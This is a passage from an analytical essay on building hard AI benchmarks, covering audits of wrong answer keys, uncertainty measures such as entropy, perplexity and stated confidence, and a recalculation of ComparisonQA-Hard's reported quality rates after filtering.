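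The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 public questions. Experts checked each question and its answer, and several models attempted the questions as a further check. The Alibaba team approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle 689. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so a revision does not always mean the question was faulty. The team approved a question only when there was positive evidence that it was sound, so the unsettled group may contain many good questions.

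The scores give a better idea of how many corrections mattered. On text questions whose wording or answer the team changed, the tested models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Across all text questions, it rose by about 8 to 12 points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the exam. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, and 10/38 is 26%.

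One of those corrections concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The original answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A model that correctly chose the midbrain would have been marked wrong under the original key, making the question more likely to pass the filter.

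The estimate of a quarter has two weaknesses. Some revisions fixed notation rather than a wrong answer. The team also used models' answers to look for errors and propose repairs. Although human experts made the final decisions, this may have brought some of the new answer keys closer to the answers models tend to give, which could explain part of the rise in scores.

These audits put the share of faulty questions between 15% and 30%, though their definitions of a faulty question vary a good deal. OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, which had a much more lenient filter and an independent second answer to every question, was 3%. Error enrichment would produce such a difference, but there are other possible causes. Specialists make more mistakes when they write very hard questions, and reviewers find those mistakes harder to catch. The exam's organisers also didn't require reviewers to verify a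 long solution.

An audit of the rejected submissions could separate these causes, but the published audits cover only questions that made it into the exam. Guo's curve for images allows a rough guess, though nobody has shown that it holds for text. If it does, the faulty share would roughly triple, because only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts, a little under 19%, got past the models. A faulty share of 5% among the submissions would then become about 15% before human review.

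### Text questions that every model fails

At one stage of cleaning up SimpleQA, a set of text questions, Haas and colleagues removed 101 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 8%, because sources disagreed about a non-numerical answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed about 70 of the 101, and about 560 of the 1,218. Keeping only the questions that Gemini missed would therefore have raised the share with conflicting sources from 8% to 12.5%. This increase is much smaller than the one on ImageNet, as one would expect when the filter is a single model that still fails many sound questions.

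Questions that no model gets right seem more likely to be faulty. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed 107 medical questions. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. In a third question, a typing error garbled the keyed answer. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so they are only suspected of being faulty.

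*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 27 items on which every generative model in a panel gave an answer different from the reference answer. Some of these items require choosing the better of two responses. In one, both responses correctly find where a line meets a parabola and differ only in how they format the mathematics. The reference answer is the plain-text version, but a reasonable person could choose either.

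When every model fails a question, the answer key may still be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of them, both from a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, had wrong keys. The others were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

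## What model uncertainty is and how it is measured

Model uncertainty appeals to benchmark builders partly because they can often measure it without looking at the answer key, which may be wrong.

Uncertainty here means a number for how unsure a model is, computed from its probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question or its stated confidence. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) count any rule that turns a question and a model's answer into a number as an uncertainty measure. A good rule gives lower numbers to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

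### Entropy over the answer options

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has four options, a builder can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute their entropy in bits:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability, and highest if all the options are equally likely.

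Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.24 bits. If the model gives each option 0.25, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four options.

With the same probabilities, the first model is right if the answer key is A and wrong if it is C. Its entropy is 0.24 bits in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the key.

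The simplest measure that includes the keyed answer is that answer's negative log probability, −log₂ *p*(key), which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Key | Result | Entropy (bits) | −log₂ *p*(key) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | Right | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | C | Wrong | 0.24 | 6.64 |
| 0.25 each | A or C | Right one time in four, by guessing | 2.00 | 2.00 |

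Entropy is key-free, while −log₂ *p*(key) is key-dependent. Papers may call both uncertainty, but the two measures select very different questions. Selecting for high entropy favors the question with 0.25 on each option, while selecting for high −log₂ *p*(key) favors the confident error in the second row, where the model is nearly certain of an answer that doesn't match the key. Incorrect answer keys tend to produce confident errors in models that know the subject. Guo ranked photographs by the probability of their labels, a key-dependent measure, and this collected almost as many wrong labels as selecting by failure did.

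Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between uncertainty and confidence. When a model is asked for the capital of France, its uncertainty depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, including Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, while its confidence in "Paris" is the probability of that answer alone. Measuring confidence in the keyed answer requires the answer key, but measuring confidence in the answer the model chose does not.

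### Perplexity

Many questions have no list of options, and their answers run to several tokens. Perplexity summarises the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. For a text *y* of *L* tokens that follows a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

where *y*₍<*l*₎ stands for the tokens before token *l*. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Dividing by *L* keeps long answers from seeming uncertain merely because they are long. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, leave out the exponential but still call the result perplexity. This changes the numbers but not the order of the questions.

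A builder can compute perplexity on three different texts. The perplexity of the model's own answer is key-free. The perplexity of the keyed answer is key-dependent. In the four-option example, it is 1.03 if the key is A and 100 if the key is C. The perplexity of the question is also key-free, but it rises when the question contains rare names or odd wording, even if the model knows the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the perplexity of a question predicts whether a model can answer it. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen one it gets right. Random guessing would score 50%. For three open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 59–62% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and only 50–52% on SimpleQA. The perplexity of the model's own answer was a better predictor.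 For the largest model, its AUROC was 75% on TriviaQA, compared with 59% for the perplexity of the question.

ComparisonQA, by Zong and colleagues, shows the effect of rare names with pairs of questions that are identical except that one names a well-known entity and the other an obscure one. Zong and colleagues turned each question and its keyed answer into a statement and measured the statement's perplexity. For Llama-3 8B, average perplexity rose from 54 for well-known entities to 82 for obscure ones, while accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. The rise in perplexity probably comes partly from missing knowledge and partly from the unfamiliar name itself, but the averages don't show how much comes from each.

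Perplexities are also hard to compare between models. Gemma-2 9B had almost the same accuracy as Llama-3 8B on both sets of questions, but its perplexities were more than twice as high, at 125 and 211.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and see how often they agree. For *M* answers, one such measure is

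$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij}$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if answers *i* and *j* are the same and 0 if they differ, or a value in between if they are partly similar. If all the answers match, *U* is 0.

Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models each SimpleQA question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, a 2024 model, an answer's frequency roughly equaled its chance of being correct.

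They counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, which can make a model seem less sure than it is. One SimpleQA question asks which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. Suppose a model answers ten times, with "KVOS-TV" four times, "KVOS" twice, "the station KVOS" twice and "KOMO" twice. The entropy of the frequencies of these four strings is 1.92 bits, even though eight of the ten answers name the same station.

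Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers with the same meaning. A language model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *q*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, a simple version is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k} q_k \log_2 q_k$$

In the example, the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Goloburda and colleagues use a fuller version that replaces *q*ₖ inside the logarithm with the total probability the model gives to the answers in the group. Computing this version requires the model's token probabilities.

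All these measures miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. If it gives the same wrong answer 100 times, its uncertainty is zero.

Repetition also takes time. On TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues needed about 140 seconds per question to compute semantic entropy for their largest model, and under 6 seconds to compute the perplexity of its answer. On the same hardware, a pool of 100,000 candidate questions would take about 160 days with semantic entropy and less than a week with perplexity. The extra time did not improve the results. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 72%, compared with 75% for perplexity.

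Measures based on repeated answers did better in other comparisons. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty measures on trivia, mathematics and programming. The agreement measure *U* above was one of the two best overall, though results varied by task. Goloburda and colleagues found small differences on 539 well-posed questions. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the average score over five models was 0.56 for perplexity, 0.59 for semantic entropy and 0.61 for the model's stated confidence.

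### Stated confidence and access to closed models

The simplest way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. If it gives a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, its uncertainty is 1 − *c*. Some researchers ask for the answer and the confidence together, while Goloburda and colleagues show the model its finished answer and ask for the probability that it is correct.

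Stated confidence works better with stronger models. On the scale above, it scored 0.43 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.86 for GPT-4.1. Some small models don't follow the instruction reliably. Zong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to give an uncertainty score 18.5% of the time.

A model's stated uncertainty depends on the prompt. Zong and colleagues measured GPT-4o's stated uncertainty on questions about obscure entities with three different prompts. It averaged 31% with a plain prompt, 46% when the prompt included worked examples, and 18% when the model first wrote a short rationale. The model's accuracy was between 85% and 87% in all three cases.

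Despite these weaknesses, stated confidence is often the only practical measure for closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that such services often don't provide token probabilities. Bakman and colleagues, however, could compute probability-based measures for GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. But the perplexity of a question or a keyed answer requires probabilities for text that the builder supplies, which services for closed models usually don't return.

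| Measure | What it needs | Available for closed models? | Uses the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over answer options | Probabilities of the option letters | Sometimes | No |
| Perplexity of the model's answer | Probabilities of the tokens it wrote | Sometimes | No |
| Perplexity of the keyed answer | Probabilities for text the builder supplies | Rarely | Yes |
| Perplexity of the question | Probabilities for text the builder supplies | Rarely | No |
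| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers per question | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to compare their meanings | Yes, in the simple version | No |
| Stated confidence | An extra instruction or a second prompt | Yes | No |

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

Combining a key-free measure with the result of grading gives four possible outcomes for each question. Each outcome has several possible causes:

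| | Model is sure | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked right** | It knows the answer, used a shortcut, or makes the same mistake as the key | It half remembers the answer, used a weak shortcut, or guessed |
| **Marked wrong** | It believes something false, fell for a misleading option, or is right and the key is wrong | It lacks the knowledge, or the question has several defensible answers |

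Adversarial selection keeps questions that models answer incorrectly, whether the models are confident or uncertain. If the builder also requires high uncertainty, this removes the confident errors, including those where a model knows the subject and the answer key is wrong, as may be the case with the oculomotor nerve question in Humanity's Last Exam.

The same rule discards valid questions about popular misconceptions, because a model that has learned a false belief from people may state it confidently. TruthfulQA was designed to detect these errors, using questions that some people answer wrongly because of such beliefs.

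The rule also fails to remove a wrong key if the model doesn't know the subject. Such a model spreads its probability over the options and probably gets the question wrong, just as it would if the key were correct.

Zong and colleagues use similar categories to assess a model's knowledge, but they measure uncertainty on the statement built from the keyed answer. In their scheme, a model is sure but wrong when it rates the keyed statement as likely on its own but picks another option when given all four, which points to misleading options. In the table above, a model is sure but wrong when it gives a confident answer that differs from the key, which may mean the key is wrong.

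One study treats a model's answer as doubtful if it is right but the model was unsure, or wrong but the model was sure. The model then takes a second test on those questions, judging whether the statement corresponding to each of the four options is true. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about obscure entities fell from 73% to 38% after this step. Lucky guesses explain some of the drop, but the second test is also much stricter. A model that judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

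### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more training data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, for example when a question is ambiguous or annotators disagree about the answer, and better training doesn't remove it. A benchmark builder wants questions that cause epistemic uncertainty, because these are sound questions the model can't yet answer, while aleatoric uncertainty is often a sign of a faulty question.

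Entropy alone can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and gives a probability of 0.5 each to Michio Sugeno, the correct answer, and another researcher. Its entropy is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. Suppose another model has learned that John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, and it gives each year a probability of 0.5 when asked for the year. Its entropy is also 1 bit, but none of it comes from missing knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues show that a model that divides its probability equally among *N* valid answers has an uncertainty of log *N* about any one of them. Real models don't always spread their probability over the valid answers.

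A wrong answer key adds neither type of uncertainty. The model is never given the key, so a mistake in the key can't lower the model's confidence in its answer.

The division into two types also fits language models imperfectly. Goloburda and colleagues point out that a user can resolve an ambiguous question by adding a detail, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible. They therefore treat missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and questions with several valid answers as separate sources of uncertainty. Ou and colleagues also consider the two types too crude, and instead trace uncertainty to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the process that turns those probabilities into text.

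To help separate the causes of uncertainty, a builder could give the model documents that contain the relevant facts and measure again. Uncertainty from missing knowledge should fall. If the model still gives sometimes one answer and sometimes another, the question or its sources may be flawed. Haas and colleagues did something similar when they used models with web search to find SimpleQA questions on which sources disagreed.

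### How well confidence tracks accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 75% of the questions where it states a confidence of 75%. A common way to score this is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where *c*ᵢ is the stated confidence on question *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

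ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was newer than several models that did much better.

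A model's average confidence can also be a misleading guide to its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 97% of the time.

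Selecting questions doesn't require good calibration, however. A builder who keeps the most uncertain half of the pool only needs the questions to be in roughly the right order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated an average success probability of 62% on 87 open conjectures in geometry but solved only nine (10%). Its probabilities still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 71%. It solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89% and two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

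Other evidence on ranking is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, especially in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging authors' ages, and found that five models' confidence had no useful relationship with whether they were right. The models also differed consistently in average confidence, so a builder who combines stated confidence from several models should compare each model's numbers with its own average.

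Stated confidence is also coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91% of the values from models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A builder can't use stated confidence to rank questions that share the same value. This coarseness may partly explain a result from Bakman and colleagues. They set cut-offs on one sample of TriviaQA questions to catch a chosen share of Llama-3 8B's wrong answers, then applied them to another sample. The share caught missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points with stated confidence, compared with 3 to 5 points with most other measures.

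Calibration depends on the answer key because accuracy does. Suppose a model answers every question correctly and always states a confidence of 100%. If 15% of the keys are wrong, it would score 85% and appear overconfident by 15 points. Two of the 41 questions in Sánchez's main test, which asks about financial documents, turned out to conflict with their own source documents.

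## Combining uncertainty with wrong answers in ComparisonQA-Hard

Zong and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used both wrong answers and uncertainty to select ComparisonQA-Hard, a set of 81,136 multiple-choice questions. They kept a question if at least three of six small models got it wrong, unless it was among the 20% of questions on which the models were least uncertain. They concluded that selecting by uncertainty was better than selecting by wrong answers at finding well-posed questions without shortcuts, and that it kept the dataset large. Their sample is too small to support the first claim, and the second follows largely from how they set up the filter.

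### How GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions

The questions come from ComparisonQA, a larger benchmark that tests whether models know less about obscure things than about famous ones. Earlier tests compared questions about famous entities with different questions about obscure ones. Zong and colleagues object that a famous name doesn't make a question easy, since many sources give Einstein's birthday but few mention his favourite fruit. So they ask the same question about a famous entity and an obscure one.

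ComparisonQA takes its entities from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and uses an entity's number of relationships there as a measure of how well known it is. An entity with more than 185 relationships counts as high-frequency and one with fewer than 107 as low-frequency. These cut-offs were set using 1,000 random entities, of which 119 were high-frequency and 621 low-frequency.

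They then matched entities from the same category, such as two universities, which gave about 293,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini read the DBpedia descriptions of both entities and followed five steps:

1. Write a question with a placeholder for the name, so that it fits both entities but has a different answer for each.
2. Answer it for each entity, in roughly the same number of words.
3. Write one misleading wrong answer for each entity.
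4. Combine the two right answers and the two misleading ones into four options.
5. Check that each entity has exactly one right answer, that nothing gives it away and that the options are about equally long. Reject the question otherwise.

GPT-4o-mini rejected only about 3% of its own questions, which left 283,455 pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same four options, so one of the wrong options for the obscure entity is the right answer for the famous one.

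The multiple-choice format allows vaguer questions than SimpleQA does. One example is a question about the main intention behind the Civil Procedure Rules. People could word a good answer in many ways, so the question would not work as free response with a single answer key. With four options, it is well-posed as long as only one is defensible.

OpenAI paid a second person to answer every SimpleQA question independently. In ComparisonQA, GPT-4o-mini took each answer from a description, and people checked only a small sample. This makes it cheap to produce hundreds of thousands of questions, but the builder needs an automatic way to remove the bad ones.

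### What experts found in 200 pairs

Three postgraduate students with experience in language-processing research judged a random sample of 200 pairs by majority vote. They approved 191 pairs (95.5%) and rejected nine (4.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty pairs is 2.4% to 8.3%.

A pair failed if either of its questions was wrong. Zong and colleagues estimate that about 2.25% of the individual questions are faulty, assuming that each rejected pair contains one bad question and one good one. But the two questions share their wording and options, so one flaw could easily make both faulty. The true figure for the sample is between 2.25% and 4.5%.

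The experts were unanimous on 88% of the 200 pairs and split on the other 24, though they rejected only nine. If one objection had been enough to reject a pair, they would have rejected between 24 and 33 pairs (12% to 16.5%), depending on how many of the nine rejections were unanimous. The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam also depended on how many experts had to object.

It is also unclear what the experts compared the answers with. If they looked up each answer independently, they could have caught mistakes in DBpedia as well as mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. If they only read the descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had used, they would have missed any error it copied from them.

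Experts then looked for shortcuts and found them in 18 of the 191 approved pairs (9.4%, 95% confidence interval 6.0% to 14.4%). GPT-4o-mini had been told to avoid shortcuts, with the Sydney tram as an example, and had checked its own work for them, but shortcuts were still about twice as common as faults.

### The two rules

The filter considers only the low-frequency question from each pair, so it starts with 283,455 candidates. Zong and colleagues gave these to six open models with about 4 to 11 billion parameters. Four were versions trained to follow instructions (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini), and the other two were Gemma-2 9B and Falcon-11B. The researchers recorded whether each model answered correctly and how uncertain it was, and kept the questions that met two conditions:

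- At least three of the six models answered wrongly.
- The question was in the top 80% when ranked by the sum of the six models' uncertainties.

They expected this to improve quality because they assumed that faulty questions and questions with shortcuts both tend to get correct, confident answers.

The uncertainty measure is perplexity. For the filter, Zong and colleagues compute it on the entire multiple-choice question rather than on the statement built from the keyed answer, because they want to take the quality of all four options into account. They do not specify which tokens enter the calculation, and there are at least three possibilities:

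| What the perplexity could cover | Uses the key? | Likely effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the question and its four options | No | Favours rare names and unusual wording |
| The keyed answer, given the question and options | Yes | Favours answers the models find unlikely, including wrong keys |
| All four statements made from the question and each option | No | Favours questions whose options all seem unfamiliar |

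Which text the perplexity covers could change which questions are kept. If it covers only the question and options, it may be a poor measure of whether a model knows the answer, as Chen and colleagues found on SimpleQA. If it covers the keyed answer, the uncertainty rule is close to a finer-grained version of the wrong-answer rule and likewise tends to select questions whose keyed answer is wrong.

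Perplexity also depends on the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the average perplexity on low-frequency questions was 82 with a plain prompt and 24 with four worked examples. The gap between questions about famous and obscure entities shrank from 27 to 2. Zong and colleagues suggest that the examples contain something familiar to the models. Another possible explanation is that the average includes the tokens of the examples, which are the same for every question and would dilute the differences. Zong and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for the filter.

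A later paper, *CritiCal* (2025), trains models to judge their own answers better and uses ComparisonQA as one of its tests. Its models did better when they reported confidence on multiple-choice questions and uncertainty on open-ended ones. That result may not apply to perplexity, but it gives anyone building a multiple-choice benchmark a reason to try more than one measure.

### The reported results

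Filtering kept 81,136 questions, or 28.6% of the candidates. GPT-4o, which was not a filter model, answered 70% of the kept questions correctly, compared with 87% of all the low-frequency questions.

These scores imply that GPT-4o missed about 3,820 of the 28,348 low-frequency questions in the test portion of ComparisonQA, and about 2,430 of the 8,101 questions in the test portion of ComparisonQA-Hard. If the smaller portion comes from the larger one, as the sizes suggest, the filter lowered the score by keeping about 64% of the questions that GPT-4o missed but only 23% of those it got right. Small models' answers and perplexities therefore helped find questions that a much stronger model also got wrong, though some of those questions may be faulty.

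Zong and colleagues report that "only 1.5% of the total questions" are low-quality after filtering and that 2.1% have shortcuts. They conclude that uncertainty was more effective than correctness at selecting good questions while maintaining the dataset's size. In the abstract of the version published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025, they write more cautiously that uncertainty can identify such questions effectively, without comparing it with correctness.

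The evidence for the comparison is a set of four heatmaps. One axis is the number of models that must answer wrongly, and the other is the proportion of the most uncertain questions to keep. Each cell is one combination of the two. The colours show these quantities:

- the fraction of the sample's faulty questions that remain
- the fraction of its questions with shortcuts that remain
- GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining questions
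- the number of questions left

The cells contain no numbers, so a reader has to estimate the values from the colours.

The first two heatmaps can make any filter look good. Discarding 71% of the questions at random would, on average, also discard 71% of the faulty ones, so the colours would show a large improvement even though the share of faulty questions in the test had not changed. A filter improves quality only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the faulty questions than of all questions.

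Small counts make the colours even harder to interpret. The sample contained nine faulty pairs, so removing one changes a value in the first heatmap by 11 percentage points. Removing one pair with a shortcut changes a value in the second by almost six points.

### Recalculating the quality rates

The rates reported before and after filtering probably don't use the denominators a reader would expect, so the improvement may not be as large as it looks. The share of faulty questions seems to fall from 4.5% to 1.5%, and the share with shortcuts from 9.4% to 2.1%.

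Three of 200 is exactly 1.5%, and four of 191 is 2.1%. The original sample had 200 pairs, of which the experts approved 191. If Zong and colleagues calculated the rates this way, they divided the number of bad questions that survived the filter by the number of questions before the filter.

The filter kept 28.6% of all candidates, so about 57 of the 200 sampled pairs should have survived. The three faulty pairs are about 5% of those 57, slightly more than before filtering. The four pairs with shortcuts are about 7% of the remaining 54 sound pairs, slightly less than before.

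The formula for error enrichment gives the same result for the faulty share. Before filtering, the faulty share π was 4.5%. The fraction *c* of faulty pairs that survived was 3/9, and the survival share *f* was 0.286:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f} = \frac{0.045 \times 0.333}{0.286} \approx 0.052$$

The numerator is 0.015, the reported 1.5%. Dividing it by the survival share gives the rate among the questions people would use.

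| | Before filtering | Reported after filtering | Recalculated after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 of 200: 4.5% (2.4–8.3%) | 1.5% | 3 of about 57: 5.3% (1.8–14.4%) |
| Shortcuts, among sound pairs | 18 of 191: 9.4% (6.0–14.4%) | 2.1% | 4 of about 54: 7.4% (2.9–17.6%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The recalculated rates are inferred, because Zong and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 pairs remained or how many of those were bad.

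The heatmaps support the inference. Their colour scale for the remaining fraction of faulty questions starts at 0.20. If 1.5% of the roughly 57 surviving pairs were faulty, at most one of the original nine faulty pairs would remain, or 11%, which is below the scale's minimum. Three of nine would be 33%, which is within the scale.

The rounded percentages support the same conclusion. A filter that keeps 28.6% would normally leave between 45 and 70 of the 200 pairs. One faulty pair would be 1.5% of the remaining pairs only if 65 to 68 were left. One pair with a shortcut would then be about 1.5% of the sound pairs, and two would be about 3%, so no whole number gives 2.1%. A fresh sample of 200 from the filtered set wouldn't fit well either, because three faulty questions would leave 197 sound ones, and four shortcuts among those would be 2.0%, not 2.1%.

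The heatmap scale for the number of questions starts at 0, and the one for faulty questions starts at 0.20. If each scale starts near the lowest value in its heatmap, the strictest filters left very few questions but kept at least two of the nine faulty pairs. Error enrichment would produce this pattern, but two pairs are too few to measure it.

### How much the sample can show

The recalculation does not show that the filter made quality worse, because both results could easily have arisen by chance. If the filter had ignored quality, three or more of the nine faulty pairs would have survived about half the time, and four or fewer of the 18 pairs with shortcuts would have survived about 40% of the time.

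The number of survivors is also uncertain. The faulty share would be 4.3% if 70 of the 200 pairs survived and 6.7% if only 45 did. The share with shortcuts would be between 6.0% and 9.5%. None of these values is close to the reported rates.

The experts also judged pairs, whereas the filter kept or discarded single questions. Suppose a rejected pair had a good question about an obscure town and a bad one about a famous city. If the filter kept only the question about the town, that question would be counted as faulty even though it was fine. The faulty share of ComparisonQA-Hard could therefore be well below 5%. It might be about half that if each rejected pair contained one bad question and the faults were evenly divided between famous and obscure entities. The share before filtering would then also be about half of 4.5%, so there would still be no clear evidence that the filter had an effect.

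Zong and colleagues chose the two settings from the results for these 200 pairs, as a compromise between quality, difficulty and size. This favored settings that did well on the sample partly by luck, so results on a new sample would probably be a little worse. Guo recommends that benchmark builders test their filter on data with reliable labels and report the error rate among the questions it keeps. For ComparisonQA-Hard, experts could estimate that rate by checking a new random sample of the 81,136 questions.

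### Why the dataset stayed large

The wrong-answer rule removed more questions than the uncertainty rule, but exactly how many each removed depends on what the 80% refers to. Zong and colleagues may have applied the uncertainty rule only to the questions that the wrong-answer rule had kept, or to the whole pool.

In the first case, the 81,136 questions are 80% of those that passed the wrong-answer rule, so about 101,400 passed it. This means the wrong-answer rule removed about 182,000 questions, or 90% of all removals, and the uncertainty rule removed about 20,300.

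In the second case, the uncertainty rule alone would remove about 56,700 questions, or 20% of the pool. The wrong-answer rule alone would remove at least 145,600, or 51%, even if three or more models had missed every question that the uncertainty rule removed.

The first estimate, 101,400 questions or 36% of the pool, is plausible given the models' scores. With worked examples in the prompt, each of the six models answered between 65% and 70% of the low-frequency questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, three or more models would miss the same question about 31% of the time. The estimate should be somewhat higher than that because models tend to miss the same questions.

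Uncertainty removed fewer questions because its setting of 0.8 kept the top 80% of the ranking. Any other ranking would keep the same number at that setting, however good or bad it was. The claim that uncertainty maintains the dataset's size therefore supports using uncertainty only if it removes more bad questions than another rule that keeps the same number.

Uncertainty does have a practical advantage here, because it allows a builder to choose the size. A count of wrong answers from six models has only a few possible cut-offs, and the number of questions falls quickly from one to the next. If each model missed a third of the questions independently, the approximate survival shares would be:

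| Minimum number of models that must be wrong | Survival share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.1% |

Real models share many mistakes, so fewer questions would pass the mildest rules and more would pass the strictest, but the jumps from one rule to the next would still be large. A builder who wants half of the pool has to choose some questions at random when using these cut-offs, but can take the more uncertain half without doing so. Any other measure with many possible values would also work, including the probability of the keyed answer.

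ComparisonQA-Hard was also large enough to drop many questions and still measure accuracy precisely. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points on all 81,136 questions and 0.5 points on the 8,101 in the test portion. Zong and colleagues could have kept only the 10,000 most uncertain questions and still had a standard error below half a point. That would have been worthwhile if more uncertain questions were better questions.

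Size matters more when people write the questions. Keeping 28.6% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would leave about 1,240, with a standard error of 1.3 points at the same accuracy. A benchmark builder with a pool of that size would benefit much more from a rule that removes bad questions but few good ones.

### Comparing the rules at equal size

A fair comparison would use each rule to select the same number of questions from the same pool. The wrong-answer rule keeps about 101,400 questions if the first reading of the 80% is right. A builder could compare these with the 101,400 questions with the highest uncertainty and 101,400 chosen at random. Experts would then judge individual questions from all three sets without knowing which set each came from. The random set would show whether either rule improves on the original pool.

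Guo made this kind of comparison between failure and low confidence on ImageNet, but his confidence measure used the label. The test for ComparisonQA would need an uncertainty measure that does not use the answer key.

The comparison must also account for difficulty. The most uncertain questions may have fewer faults than those that three models got wrong, but they may also be easier, and someone building a hard test might reasonably accept a few more faults. Measuring GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions without faults in each set would separate real difficulty from the effect of incorrect answer keys.

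A simpler test of what uncertainty added to the wrong-answer rule is to compare the questions it removed with those it kept. On the first reading, the uncertainty filter removed about 20,300 questions that three or more models had missed and kept 81,136. If the filter works as intended, faults and shortcuts should be more common among the questions it removed. The sample of 200 pairs provides almost no evidence on this, because only about 14 of them would be among the questions removed at this step. At the original rates, those 14 would include about one pair with a shortcut and probably no more than one faulty pair.

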